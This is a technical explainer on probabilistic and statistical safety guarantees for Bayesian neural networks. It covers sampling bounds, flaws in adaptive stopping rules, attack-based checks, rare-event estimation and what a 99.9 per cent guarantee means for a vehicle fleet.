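# Statistical and sure safety guarantees for Bayesian neural networks

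## What does it mean for a Bayesian neural network to be safe?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies and shifts its inputs to compute an output. Ordinary training finds a single value for each weight, whereas Bayesian training finds a distribution that favours values which explain the training data well. The disagreement among the networks in that distribution is a measure of uncertainty. This makes BNNs appealing in safety-critical fields such as driving and healthcare, where high uncertainty can trigger a cautious action or a handover to a person.

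For a network with fixed weights, the statement "no small change to this image alters the classification" is either true or false. A BNN has a distribution over weights, which can cover infinitely many networks. The statement may be true for some of them and false for others, so it holds with some probability. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimated such a probability from random samples. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved lower bounds on it.

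### From prior to posterior

Write f^w for the ordinary network that results from fixing the weights at the vector w. Bayesian training starts from a prior, p(w), which is a distribution over weights chosen before any data come in. Ideally the prior would express what is already known about the task. But it is hard to work out what a distribution over weights implies about the functions a network computes, so the usual choice is a wide Gaussian that commits to little, as Wicker (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, explains. The likelihood, p(D|w), measures how well f^w accounts for the training data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

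p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) · p(w)

The posterior of a Bayesian neural network (BNN) is the distribution over its weights given the training data. Drawing one weight vector from the posterior and holding it fixed gives an ordinary, deterministic network, called a sampled network. Much of the work on BNN safety relies on this step, because any tool that analyses ordinary networks also works on a sampled one.

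The posterior of a realistic network has no closed form, because normalizing the proportionality above requires an integral over all possible weight vectors, which the network's non-linear layers make impossible to solve analytically. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior, and three methods recur in the literature on BNN safety.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weight vectors by running a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. The walk moves like a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. HMC gives the ball a random push and simulates its motion over a long distance before recording the next sample. It assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior, and the distribution of its samples converges to the posterior as the number of samples goes to infinity. However, its steps need gradients over the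 whole training set, which becomes impractical as the data grow.

Gaussian variational inference replaces the posterior with a Gaussian q(w) and adjusts the parameters of q to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. Most implementations give each weight its own mean and variance and treat the weights as independent, so sampling takes little computation and the method scales well. However, the optimisation finds only a local optimum, and the true posterior may be far from Gaussian.

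Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, which turns the network into a distribution over networks whose weights are the trained weights multiplied by random variables equal to 0 or 1. Sampling a network only requires drawing values for these variables.

The choice of inference method affects safety even where it hardly affects accuracy. Cardelli and colleagues used HMC, variational inference and dropout to train a network with 512 hidden units to tell handwritten ones from sevens. They then estimated how likely the output was to stay stable as they enlarged the permitted change to an image. The estimate fell smoothly with HMC and variational inference, but with dropout it went almost directly from 1 to 0, as if the weights had hardly any spread. Cardelli and colleagues suspect that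 dropout understates the uncertainty about the weights.

A probability of safety therefore applies to the distribution from which the deployed weights are drawn, whether or not that distribution resembles the exact posterior. Papers in the field commonly call the approximation the "posterior" too. The distinction matters in federated learning, where several parties train models on their own data and then merge them. Kebriaei (2026) points out in *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* that merging changes the distribution of the weights, so safety certificates for the separate models do not directly cover the merged one.

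### Input regions, safe outputs and verifiers

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong or dangerous output. Early work found such changes for nearly every input to a leading image classifier, including inputs it had classified correctly.

Ruling them out requires a claim about a whole region of inputs. The input region T is the set of inputs over which safety is required. In image recognition, it is usually a ball around one test image x*, containing all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some ε. With colour intensities on a scale of 0 to 255, ε = 2/255 lets every intensity change by up to two steps. Such a ball misses many images that a person would consider equivalent, such as a slightly rotated copy, but Wicker notes that there is rarely a simple mathematical expression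 for "looks the same". T can also describe something other than noise. In an aircraft collision-avoidance test by Wicker and colleagues, T was a box of encounter geometries (distance, vertical separation and the motion of the two aircraft) in which the network must not recommend a descent of 1,500 feet per minute or more.

The safe output set S is the set of acceptable outputs. The 2020 paper describes S by a finite list of linear inequalities on the outputs y, written C·y + d ≥ 0. A classifier needs one inequality per rival class, requiring the favoured class to score at least as high as the rival. A regression model needs an upper and a lower limit around a target value. For a classifier, the meaning of "safe" depends on which class is chosen as the favoured one. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Wicker and colleagues chose the class that the BNN itself predicts for x*. A BNN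 that misclassifies the original image and all its neighbours in the same way then counts as perfectly safe, because the property requires predictions to be stable but not correct.

A deterministic verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove, for one network with fixed weights, that every input in T leads to an output in S. An attack algorithm cannot replace it, because it only searches T for a counterexample, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample for every case it can handle. However, the exact problem is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, so no known method solves all instances in a time that grows moderately with their size. Incomplete verifiers save time by enclosing the reachable outputs in a larger, simpler shape. If the shape fits inside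 S, the network is safe. If part of it lies outside S, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in that part. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma and Samavi, 2026) describes this trade-off as faster verification for looser bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) compares current tools.

### Probabilistic safety and the safe weight set

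With T and S in place, Wicker and colleagues define probabilistic safety as the probability that a sampled network maps every input in T into S:

P_safe(T,S) = Prob(for all x in T, f^w(x) is in S)

The only random quantity in this definition is w, which follows the posterior. The definition puts no distribution on the inputs, so a single bad point in T makes a sampled network unsafe, however rarely that point would occur. This strictness is useful because adversarial examples often occupy a negligible portion of the input space, as Cardelli and colleagues observe, and would barely affect an average over inputs.

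*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) calls the same quantity probabilistic robustness. The 2019 paper starts from the opposite event, that T contains at least one input whose output differs from the output at x* by more than a threshold. It also studies a variant in which the class label is drawn at random from the network's output probabilities. Ambiguous images score badly on that variant even if all sampled networks agree about them, whereas P_safe depends only on uncertainty about the weights.

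Wicker illustrates the calculation with a toy posterior of five classifiers, each a line dividing the plane into two classes. The region T is a disc around a test point, and a classifier counts towards the probability of safety only if it classifies the whole disc correctly. Three of the lines do, with posterior probabilities 0.35, 0.21 and 0.10. The fourth cuts through the disc and classifies most of it correctly, and the fifth gets all of it wrong. The probability of safety is therefore 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66.

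The same addition works for a continuous posterior once the safe networks are gathered into a set. Let H be the maximal safe weight set, which contains every weight vector whose network maps all of T into S:

H = {w : for all x in T, f^w(x) is in S}

A sampled network is safe exactly when its weights lie in H. The probability of drawing a safe network is therefore the posterior probability of H, found by integrating the posterior over that set:

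P_safe(T,S) = P(H) = 1 − P(K)

where K is the complement of H, the weights for which at least one input in T leads outside S. The proof takes one line, since both sides describe the same event, but the change of viewpoint is useful. A question about the behaviour of random functions on a region of inputs has become a question about the size of a region of weights.

Computing that size exactly is infeasible for realistic networks. Deciding whether a single weight vector belongs to H means verifying an ordinary neural network, which is an NP-complete problem. An exact answer would require deciding this for every weight vector in a space with one dimension per weight, and the traffic-sign network in the 2019 experiments had over four million weights. H is also generally not connected, so unsafe weights can separate regions of safe ones. Even if H were known, one would still have to integrate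 the posterior over it.

### Why "for all x" stands inside the probability

A more obvious measure of safety can be far too optimistic. It takes each input in T separately, computes the probability that a sampled network treats it safely, and uses the lowest of these probabilities. Published methods for BNNs worked one input at a time before 2019. A network with a single weight is enough to show the problem.

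Let f(x) = wx, where w is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Take T = [−1, 1] and let S contain all outputs of at most 1. For a given input x other than 0, the output is safe with probability Φ(1/|x|), where Φ(z) is the probability that w is at most z. This probability is lowest at the two ends of T, where it is Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, so each individual input in T is safe with at least that probability.

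A network is safe on all of T at once only if its weight lies between −1 and 1, since a weight above 1 produces an output above 1 at x = 1, and a weight below −1 does the same at x = −1. Weights in this range have probability 0.683 under the normal distribution. The two figures differ because different weights fail at different inputs. Checking x = 1 or x = −1 alone counts only one of these groups as failures, while safety on all of T excludes both.

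The difference corresponds to what an attacker knows. An attacker who must choose an input before the weight is drawn can cause an unsafe output with probability at most 0.159. An attacker who sees the weight first can pick the end of T where the network fails, and succeeds with probability 0.317. P_safe covers the second attacker.

P_safe cannot exceed the lowest pointwise safety probability, as Wicker and colleagues prove, because a network that is safe on all of T is safe at each point in T. But high pointwise probabilities do not guarantee a high P_safe. Suppose T contains 100 inputs, and each fails on a separate 1% of the posterior. Every input is then safe with probability 0.99, but P_safe is 0 because every sampled network fails on one of the inputs.

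### A running example

A second one-weight network is more like a trained model, with its weight concentrated around a sensible value. Let f(x) = wx again, but now let w be normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The nominal input is 1 and may shift by up to 0.1 either way, so T = [0.9, 1.1]. Outputs of at most 1.5 are acceptable, so S = {y : y ≤ 1.5}.

For a positive weight, the largest output over T occurs at x = 1.1 and equals 1.1w. This stays within the limit as long as w is at most 1.5/1.1, or about 1.364. Zero and negative weights never produce a positive output, so they are safe as well. The maximal safe weight set H therefore consists of all weights up to 1.364. That boundary lies 1.818 standard deviations above the mean, and the normal distribution puts a probability of 0.9655 below it:

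P_safe(T,S) = Φ((1.364 − 1)/0.2) = 0.9655

About one sampled network in 29 is unsafe. All the unsafe weights fail at the same end of T, x = 1.1, so the lowest pointwise safety probability is also 0.9655, and the gap in the earlier example disappears. Checking only the unperturbed input, x = 1, would still underestimate the risk. The output there is safe with probability 0.994, so the check would find 0.6 per cent of the networks unsafe, although 3.45 per cent have an unsafe input somewhere in T.

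The meaning of the 0.9655 figure depends on how the BNN is deployed. If a system samples one set of weights and keeps it, 0.0345 is the chance that it runs on an unsafe network. Many systems instead average the outputs of a large number of sampled networks, and Wicker concedes that a value such as 0.513 then leaves it unclear whether an adversarial example exists. Decision robustness addresses that case by requiring that the decision based on the averaged prediction stay acceptable for every input in T.

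### Three forms of guarantee

P_safe can be computed from a table of the normal distribution for the one-weight network, but not for larger networks, where a safety claim can take three forms. A statistical guarantee is an estimate of P_safe from random samples that has at most a chosen small probability of being off by more than a chosen error. Cardelli and colleagues set both the probability and the error to 0.075 in their experiments. A certified lower bound is a number proved to be no greater than P_safe, with no risk of a misleading sample. In the running example, 0.91 would be a valid but cautious bound, while 0.97 would be too high. Sure safety means that every possible execution is safe, even those with zero probability. The running example is not surely safe unless something prevents the system from ever using a weight above 1.364.

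## How does sampling give a statistical guarantee?

Each network drawn from the posterior is either safe on all of T or not, so the fraction of safe networks in a sample is an estimate of P_safe. If 93 of 100 sampled networks are safe, the estimate is 0.93. To attach an error bound and a confidence level to the estimate, Cardelli and colleagues adapted a method from statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a random system meets a requirement by simulating the system many times.

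### The sampling loop

Let p be the unknown probability and p̂ the estimate. Before sampling starts, the user chooses an error θ and a failure probability γ. The method must then satisfy

Prob(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ γ

Cardelli and colleagues call γ the "confidence", although a smaller γ means a stricter guarantee. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw a weight vector w from the posterior or its approximation.
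2. Check whether the sampled network f^w has the property of interest on T.
3. Record 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. Divide the number of ones by the number of draws n to get p̂.
5. Work out how many draws the results so far call for. Stop if n has reached that number, and otherwise return to step 1.

The loop needs no formula for the posterior, only a way to sample from it, and any verifier for ordinary networks can do the check in step 2. A later study of autonomous driving reused the scheme because it works with any check. The statistical guarantee requires independent draws, which HMC does not automatically supply. Almost all the computing time goes into step 2, since each draw requires analysing a whole neural network, so the number of draws largely determines whether the method is practical.

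### Two properties to estimate

The 2019 paper poses two problems, both about the chance that something goes wrong in T. Write σ(f^w(x)) for the class likelihoods of a sampled network, the list of probabilities that it assigns to the possible classes of x. Problem 1 concerns a change in these likelihoods:

p₁ = Prob(some x in T has |σ(f^w(x*)) − σ(f^w(x))| > δ)

Here x* is the test image, δ is a threshold that the user picks, and the bars stand for a chosen measure of the difference between two lists. Only w is random, so p₁ reflects model uncertainty, the uncertainty about the weights. The quantity 1 − p₁ closely resembles P_safe, except that Problem 1 compares each sampled network with its own output at x* instead of using a fixed set S of acceptable outputs. Two networks that disagree about x* can therefore both count as robust if neither changes its output much within T.

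Problem 2 concerns the class label. A network that gives "seven" a likelihood of 0.8 doesn't always answer "seven" in this formulation. It draws its label m(x) at random and answers "seven" 80 per cent of the time. The problem is to find

p₂ = Prob(some x in T has m(x) ≠ m(x*))

This probability includes both model uncertainty and data uncertainty, which is the ambiguity of the image itself. Suppose every sampled network assigns likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 to two classes at every input in T, including x*. The likelihoods never change, so p₁ is 0. But two labels drawn independently agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so comparing x* with just one other input already gives a failure probability of 0.48.

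Taken literally, Problem 2 would require drawing a fresh label for each of the infinitely many inputs in T, and at least one would almost always differ from the label drawn for x*. In practice, Cardelli and colleagues compare x* with a single worst-case input, the one at which the label drawn for x* has the lowest likelihood. In their tests, Problem 2 behaved much like Problem 1 with δ set near the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

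### How many networks are enough?

The simplest answer is the Chernoff bound, which other authors name after Okamoto or Hoeffding. It holds for every value of p:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With the 2019 paper's settings, θ = γ = 0.075, this gives 3.283/0.01125 = 291.9, so 292 draws are enough. Halving θ for more precision quadruples the number of draws, while dividing γ by ten for more confidence raises it only from 292 to 497.

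The Chernoff bound has to cover the worst case, p = 0.5, where yes-or-no results vary most. A single result has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.9. Massart's bound accounts for this difference, so it needs fewer draws when p is near 0 or 1, but it depends on p, which is unknown.

Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, get around this by replacing p with the most pessimistic value in a confidence interval. They split the permitted failure probability γ in two. A part α covers the chance that the interval [a, b] misses p, and the remaining γ − α covers the chance that the estimate is off by more than θ anyway. In the notation used here, the number of draws must satisfy

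n > (2/(9θ²)) · ln(2/(γ − α)) · (3b + θ)(3(1 − b) − θ) if b < 1/2

n > (2/(9θ²)) · ln(2/(γ − α)) · (3(1 − a) + θ)(3a + θ) if a > 1/2

If the interval contains 1/2, the Chernoff bound is better. Cardelli and colleagues' algorithm always uses the smaller of the two numbers.

With α = 0.05, the factor in front of the brackets is 173.1. An interval whose upper end is at most 0.1 then needs at most 171 draws, and one whose lower end is at least 0.9 needs at most 181. Between about 0.23 and 0.79, the Chernoff bound needs fewer draws, 292, than Massart's, because splitting γ makes the logarithm in Massart's bound larger.

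Counting safe networks should take as many draws as counting unsafe ones. The figures of 171 and 181 differ because *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017) states the bound for p above 1/2 with 3p + θ in the last bracket, while its proof gives 3p − θ. With the sign from the proof, both cases need 171 draws. The printed version is harmless because it only makes the sample slightly larger than necessary.

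The choice of α also affects the number of draws needed. Cardelli and colleagues set α to two-thirds of γ. In experiments with θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, Jegourel and colleagues needed the fewest draws when α was a much smaller share of γ. The best α was between 0.0001 and 0.001 when p was 0.02, and between 0.01 and 0.015 when p was 0.25. Because the best α depends on p, nobody can choose it exactly in advance.

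### Does checking after every draw preserve the confidence?

The loop recalculates the required number of draws each time, so the stopping point depends on the results. This can distort the estimate. A lucky run of safe networks both raises p̂ and narrows the interval, so the loop may stop just when p̂ is too high.

Jegourel and colleagues claim that their algorithm is correct because their bound holds for any number of successes and draws. But the proof in their 2017 paper treats n as fixed. For any one n, a 95 per cent interval misses p at most 5 per cent of the time. If the interval is recalculated after every draw, it has many chances to miss p, and the proof doesn't limit the probability that it does so at least once.

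In the same paper, Jegourel and colleagues reject a simpler rule, which stops sampling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. They explain that a long run of successes can shrink the interval too early, and that no theorem applies to the first n at which it looks narrow enough. A similar objection applies to their own rule when the interval changes after every draw.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, point out that stopping at the first sufficiently narrow interval is unsound, because the estimate and the width of the interval are correlated. They accept the approach of Jegourel and colleagues as sound, but describe it as a two-step method, in which a preliminary sample gives a rough interval that determines the size of the main sample. The confidence level that Cardelli and colleagues state is therefore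 proved for a fixed sample of 292 networks and could also be proved for a two-step version, but it has not been proved for the loop they printed, which checks its stopping condition after every draw.

The algorithm's reliability depends on which confidence interval it uses. Jegourel and colleagues ran it 200 times for each of seven values of p, with a stated confidence of 95 per cent. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution, at least 99 per cent of runs landed within the permitted error for every value of p. With the textbook Wald interval, which relies on a normal approximation, only 92.5 per cent did at p = 0.01. These runs suggest that, with exact intervals, the method exceeds the permitted error much less often than the stated confidence allows, but 200 runs at each of seven values do not prove that the guarantee holds for all p.

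Cardelli and colleagues do not specify which interval they use, and the choice matters at their settings. If every network so far has been safe, the Wald interval has zero width and the loop stops after 40 draws with an estimate of 1. That estimate is wrong by more than θ if p is just under 0.925, and a BNN with such a p produces 40 safe networks in a row with probability 0.044. This case alone accounts for more than half of the permitted 0.075 probability of a false estimate. With a Clopper–Pearson interval, the loop needs 97 safe draws in a row before it can stop, which the same BNN produces with probability of about 0.0005.

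There are several ways to restore a proof:

- Fix the sample size in advance. Budde and colleagues choose the smallest n for which the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough in the worst case, and report the interval's midpoint. For θ = γ = 0.075 this takes just over 150 draws, about half the Chernoff number.
- Make each check stricter, so that all the checks together have the intended failure probability. Frey worked out such a correction, but Budde and colleagues note that it becomes very hard to compute for samples of only 100 to 1,000.
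- Divide the failure probability among the checks. Parmentier and Legay, in *Adaptive Stopping Algorithms Based on Concentration Inequalities*, allow check number t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). These shares add up to 1 however long the sampling continues. Their algorithm controls the error relative to p, whereas the scheme for BNNs controls the absolute error.
- Use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain p at once with the stated probability. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) brings this tool to model checking.

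At the tolerances of the 2019 paper, stopping early saves few draws compared with a fixed Clopper–Pearson sample. It saves many more when the tolerance is tight and p is close to 0 or 1. For θ = 0.01, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the algorithm of Jegourel and colleagues with exact intervals stopped after an average of 4,095 draws, while the Chernoff bound requires 18,445.

### Verifying or attacking each sampled network

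The statistics describe whatever step 2 records, and Cardelli and colleagues use two very different checks.

The first is reachability analysis, using a method by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska. For a network with fixed weights, the method bounds the outputs that inputs in T can produce and finds the inputs in T at which an output is lowest and highest. One of these two inputs is the worst case for the property, so it is enough to test the property there.

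The other check is a gradient attack. The gradient shows how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and the attack moves the image in the direction that lowers the network's confidence in its class. The method by Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step, while the stronger method by Madry and colleagues takes several. ε sets the strength of both attacks. Cardelli and colleagues run the attack separately on each sampled network, which corresponds to an attacker who sees the weights before choosing an input.

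When an attack misses an unsafe input, the loop records the network as safe, and more sampling does not correct the mistake. With attacks in step 2, p̂ estimates the probability that a sampled network withstands the attack, which is at least as high as the probability that it is safe. The error θ and failure probability γ still hold for this estimate of resistance to the attack, but they do not bound how much it may overstate robustness.

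An incomplete verifier can underestimate the proportion of safe networks if the loop counts every inconclusive result as unsafe. If both checks were run on the same sampled networks, the proportion that are safe would therefore lie between the proportion the verifier proves safe and the proportion for which the attack finds no counterexample.

### The running example

In the running example, f(x) = wx with x between 0.9 and 1.1, checking a sampled network only requires testing whether w is at most 1.364. The true probability of safety is 0.9655.

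In a fixed sample of 292 networks, about 10 will be unsafe. If exactly 10 are, the estimate is 282/292 = 0.966. Under the statistical guarantee, P_safe is within 0.075 of this estimate, so it lies between 0.891 and 1. This supports a claim that at least 85 per cent of sampled networks are safe, but not a claim of 95 per cent.

The adaptive loop usually needs fewer draws. Suppose that 5 of the first 150 networks are unsafe and the loop has not yet stopped. The lower end of the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of safety is 0.924. At that value, Massart's bound on the number of draws needed is 149.5, so the loop stops and reports an estimated probability of safety of 145/150 = 0.967.

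The missing proof for repeated checks makes no practical difference here. The estimate cannot exceed the true value by 0.075, since it would then be above 1. It can fall short by more than 0.075 only if the loop stops with over 10.9 per cent of its sampled networks unsafe. With that many failures, the loop cannot stop before draw 192, and by then at least 22 networks would have to be unsafe, compared with an expected 6.6. Adding the Chernoff bounds for every possible stopping point from draw 192 onward shows that the probability of such an error is below 0.001.

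A poor attack would cause a larger error. Gradient attacks find the worst input in this example, x = 1.1, because the output rises steadily with x for any positive weight. But if an attack took only half the permitted step, it would stop at x = 1.05, where the output is safe with probability 0.984. The loop's estimate would then approach 0.984 instead of 0.9655, and drawing more networks would not correct it, because the attack would miss more than half of the unsafe networks.

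### Experiments on digits and traffic signs

Cardelli and colleagues applied the scheme to all three inference methods. For Problem 1, they used reachability analysis on networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens in the MNIST dataset. Analysing whole images would have taken too long, so they let only the pixels of one small feature vary. The results therefore cover only changes to that feature, and only two images were tested.

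Robustness fell as the permitted change grew and as the threshold δ shrank, as it must. It declined smoothly for HMC and variational inference but dropped suddenly for dropout. The changes were more pronounced for HMC than for variational inference. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian shape that variational inference imposes on the posterior may be inadequate under adversarial conditions, but results from two images are weak evidence for that explanation.

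For Problem 2 they used gradient attacks, which are fast enough for whole images. They estimated the robustness of 50 test images from the full ten-digit dataset at several attack strengths. Each image took about 120 seconds on average, or roughly 0.4 seconds for each of the 292 sampled networks. The guarantee applies to each image separately, so with γ = 0.075 it allows three or four of the 50 estimates to be off by more than θ.

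With dropout, and to a lesser extent with variational inference, most images had a robustness near 0 or near 1, while the HMC values stayed closer to the average. Dropout held up well against weak attacks, but as the attacks grew stronger, HMC became relatively more robust. However, the HMC network classified only about 87 per cent of the test digits correctly. Cardelli and colleagues conclude that a user who only cares about ordinary inputs would choose dropout for its accuracy, while a user making risky decisions might accept lower accuracy to gain robustness. The single-step attack gave slightly different numbers but showed the same trade-off.

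The traffic-sign network was larger, with a convolutional layer of 25 3-by-3-pixel filters followed by 256 hidden units. It was trained to distinguish two classes of sign from a German benchmark, and the HMC version reached about 92 per cent accuracy. These networks were generally less robust than the digit networks. Under strong attacks, robustness fell quickly to zero with variational inference but stayed above zero with HMC and dropout.

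In the preprint, Cardelli and colleagues took the HMC result as a sign that the network kept some resistance to attack. In the published version, they attribute the difference to the random labels of Problem 2. Even when an attack shifts the likelihoods, a network that still gives the original class a likelihood of 0.3 will draw that label 30 per cent of the time. The networks trained with variational inference were overconfident in their wrong answers, so they hardly ever drew the original label. Part of the apparent robustness of HMC and dropout under strong attack therefore comes from uncertainty. A system that always picks the most likely class would not benefit from this uncertainty, because the attack would already have changed its answer.

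## What does a statistical guarantee leave open?

Cardelli and colleagues set both the error θ and the failure probability γ to 0.075 in their experiments. With these settings, an estimate of 1.0 supports only the claim that P_safe is at least 0.925, with 92.5 per cent confidence. The figures match because θ and γ are equal, but 0.925 bounds a property of the BNN, while 92.5 per cent is the confidence level of the test.

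### The safety probability and the confidence level

Drawing more networks makes the test more reliable but does not make the BNN safer. If P_safe is 0.6, a larger sample only makes us more certain that four networks in ten are unsafe.

The confidence level means that, over many repetitions, at least 92.5 per cent of tests at these settings give an estimate within 0.075 of the true P_safe. It does not mean that the tested BNN has a 92.5 per cent chance of having a P_safe above 0.925. The BNN's P_safe is a fixed number, and giving a probability that it lies above 0.925 would require another prior, over the possible values of P_safe.

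The confidence level also applies to one test at a time. A user who wants 92.5 per cent confidence that all 50 estimates in the digit experiment are right can divide γ by 50. The Chernoff bound then requires 640 networks per image instead of 292.

A sample without failures supports a stronger claim than the Chernoff bound does. Suppose the user fixes the sample size at 292 networks in advance and all of them are safe. If P_safe were below 0.991, the probability of getting 292 safe networks out of 292 would be less than 0.075. The user can therefore claim with the same 92.5 per cent confidence that P_safe is at least 0.991.

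### How many clean checks rule out a rare failure?

The same reasoning shows how much sampling a very small failure probability requires. Let q = 1 − P_safe be the probability that a sampled network is unsafe. The probability that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

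Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a failure probability of one in a million takes about three million clean checks. The computing times below assume 0.41 seconds per check, as in the digit experiment:

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean checks needed (95% confidence) | Computing time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 20 minutes |
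| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 39 years |

The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel on many machines. But these times are for gradient attacks, and a verifier would usually take longer.

A single failure in the sample raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A user who planned three million checks and found one unsafe network could rule out only failure probabilities above 1.6 in a million. Sampling until the limit looks better would bring back the problem of repeated checks, so the user has to fix the sample size in advance.

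The rule of three still requires far fewer networks than estimating a tiny probability with the Chernoff bound. With θ set to one in a million and γ to 0.05, the Chernoff bound requires 1.8 trillion networks, because its sample size grows with 1/θ² rather than with 1/q, as in the rule of three.

### Looking for rare failures directly

Most of those millions of checks examine networks that are obviously safe. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing weights from a different distribution, in which unsafe networks are common. To correct for the biased draw, it counts each unsafe network in proportion to its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one.

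The one-weight network f(x) = wx illustrates the saving. With the standard deviation of its weight reduced from 0.2 to 0.0765, only one sampled network in a million is unsafe, meaning that its weight is above 1.364. Drawing weights instead from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on 1.364 makes half the draws unsafe, and 1,000 draws then estimate the one-in-a-million probability with a standard error of about 7 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 190 million draws for the same precision.

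This works because the location of the unsafe weights is known. Suppose that outputs below 0.573 were also unacceptable. Weights below 0.636 would then be unsafe too, which would double the true failure probability. The shifted distribution would almost never produce these weights, because they lie more than nine standard deviations from its centre. The estimate would therefore be half the true probability, and the sample would contain no sign of the error.

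Importance sampling also requires a formula for the original density, at least up to a constant. It becomes unreliable in high dimensions, where a few draws can dominate the estimate. For this reason, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting instead.

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Webb and colleagues apply it to a network with fixed weights and random inputs. They give each input a score that rises as the input gets closer to violating the safety property and reaches zero when it does. Their algorithm starts with N random inputs and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. It copies these until there are N inputs again, then moves each copy through M random steps, never letting its score fall below the lowest score kept. The algorithm repeats this until that lowest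 score reaches zero. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions kept, so an event with probability one in a million takes about six rounds.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found a violation of all 172, while ordinary sampling missed eight, even with ten billion samples per property. Splitting typically took three seconds per run, compared with three minutes for ordinary sampling.

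For a BNN, the random quantity would be the weight vector, and the score would have to measure how close a sampled network comes to an unsafe output anywhere in T. A verifier that returns only yes or no cannot provide this score. Each evaluation would also require analysing a network over all of T, whereas Webb and colleagues only had to run a network on one input.

With the main settings, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, splitting uses ten million evaluations per level, more than the three million clean checks needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure. For a network with about two million parameters, the settings were N = 300 and up to 2,000 steps, or up to 600,000 evaluations per level. At 600,000 per level, a one-in-a-million event takes about 3.6 million evaluations, which is still more than three million. A one-in-a-billion event would take about 5.4 million evaluations, compared with three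 billion clean checks.

Splitting, however, gives up the proven error bound. The estimate is unbiased only if the score varies continuously and the random steps sample each level perfectly. In practice, the steps sample each level only approximately, and the search could miss a small pocket of unsafe weights surrounded by very safe ones. Webb and colleagues judged the accuracy from repeated runs and comparisons with ordinary sampling. These checks support the method on their test problems but do not give a confidence level for a new one. Their algorithm also stops and reports zero once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold, which does not prove that the true probability is below that threshold.

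### Is 99.9 per cent enough for a fleet?

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) argue in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* that a 99.9 per cent safety guarantee for an autonomous vehicle is insufficient if millions of vehicles are deployed. The consequences of such a guarantee depend on how often the system draws its weights.

A manufacturer might install a Bayesian neural network with a P_safe of exactly 0.999 in one million vehicles. If each vehicle draws its own weights once, the expected number of vehicles with an unsafe network is 1,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If the manufacturer draws one set of weights and installs it in every vehicle, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that no vehicle has an unsafe network and a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them do. The expected number is 1,000 in both cases, but the risks are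 different.

A manufacturer that installs the same weights in every vehicle can also run a verifier on the chosen network before release. If the verifier proves the network safe on T, its safety there no longer depends on P_safe. If each vehicle has its own weights, the manufacturer would have to run the verifier a million times. At 0.41 seconds per run, this would take about five days, though a real verifier may well be slower.

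Lechner and colleagues study controllers that draw new weights at every time step. At ten decisions per second, a P_safe of 0.999 means that a vehicle uses an unsafe network about once every 100 seconds. Most of these draws may cause no harm, because the network may handle the current input correctly. But over a long drive, a guarantee that allows a 0.1 per cent chance of an unsafe network at each draw offers little protection.

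The objection to a 99.9 per cent guarantee is therefore sound when each vehicle or each decision has its own draw. It applies equally to a proved lower bound of 0.999, which also allows 1,000 unsafe vehicles in a fleet of one million. The objection is much weaker for smaller failure probabilities. If the failure probability q is one in a billion and each vehicle has one draw, the expected number of unsafe vehicles in the fleet is 0.001. Sampling is then impractical mainly because confirming such a small probability takes three billion checks without a failure.

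All vehicles in the fleet draw from the same posterior, so if the test gave a misleading result, P_safe is lower than claimed for every vehicle. A 95 per cent confidence level therefore does not mean that the claim holds for 95 per cent of the vehicles.

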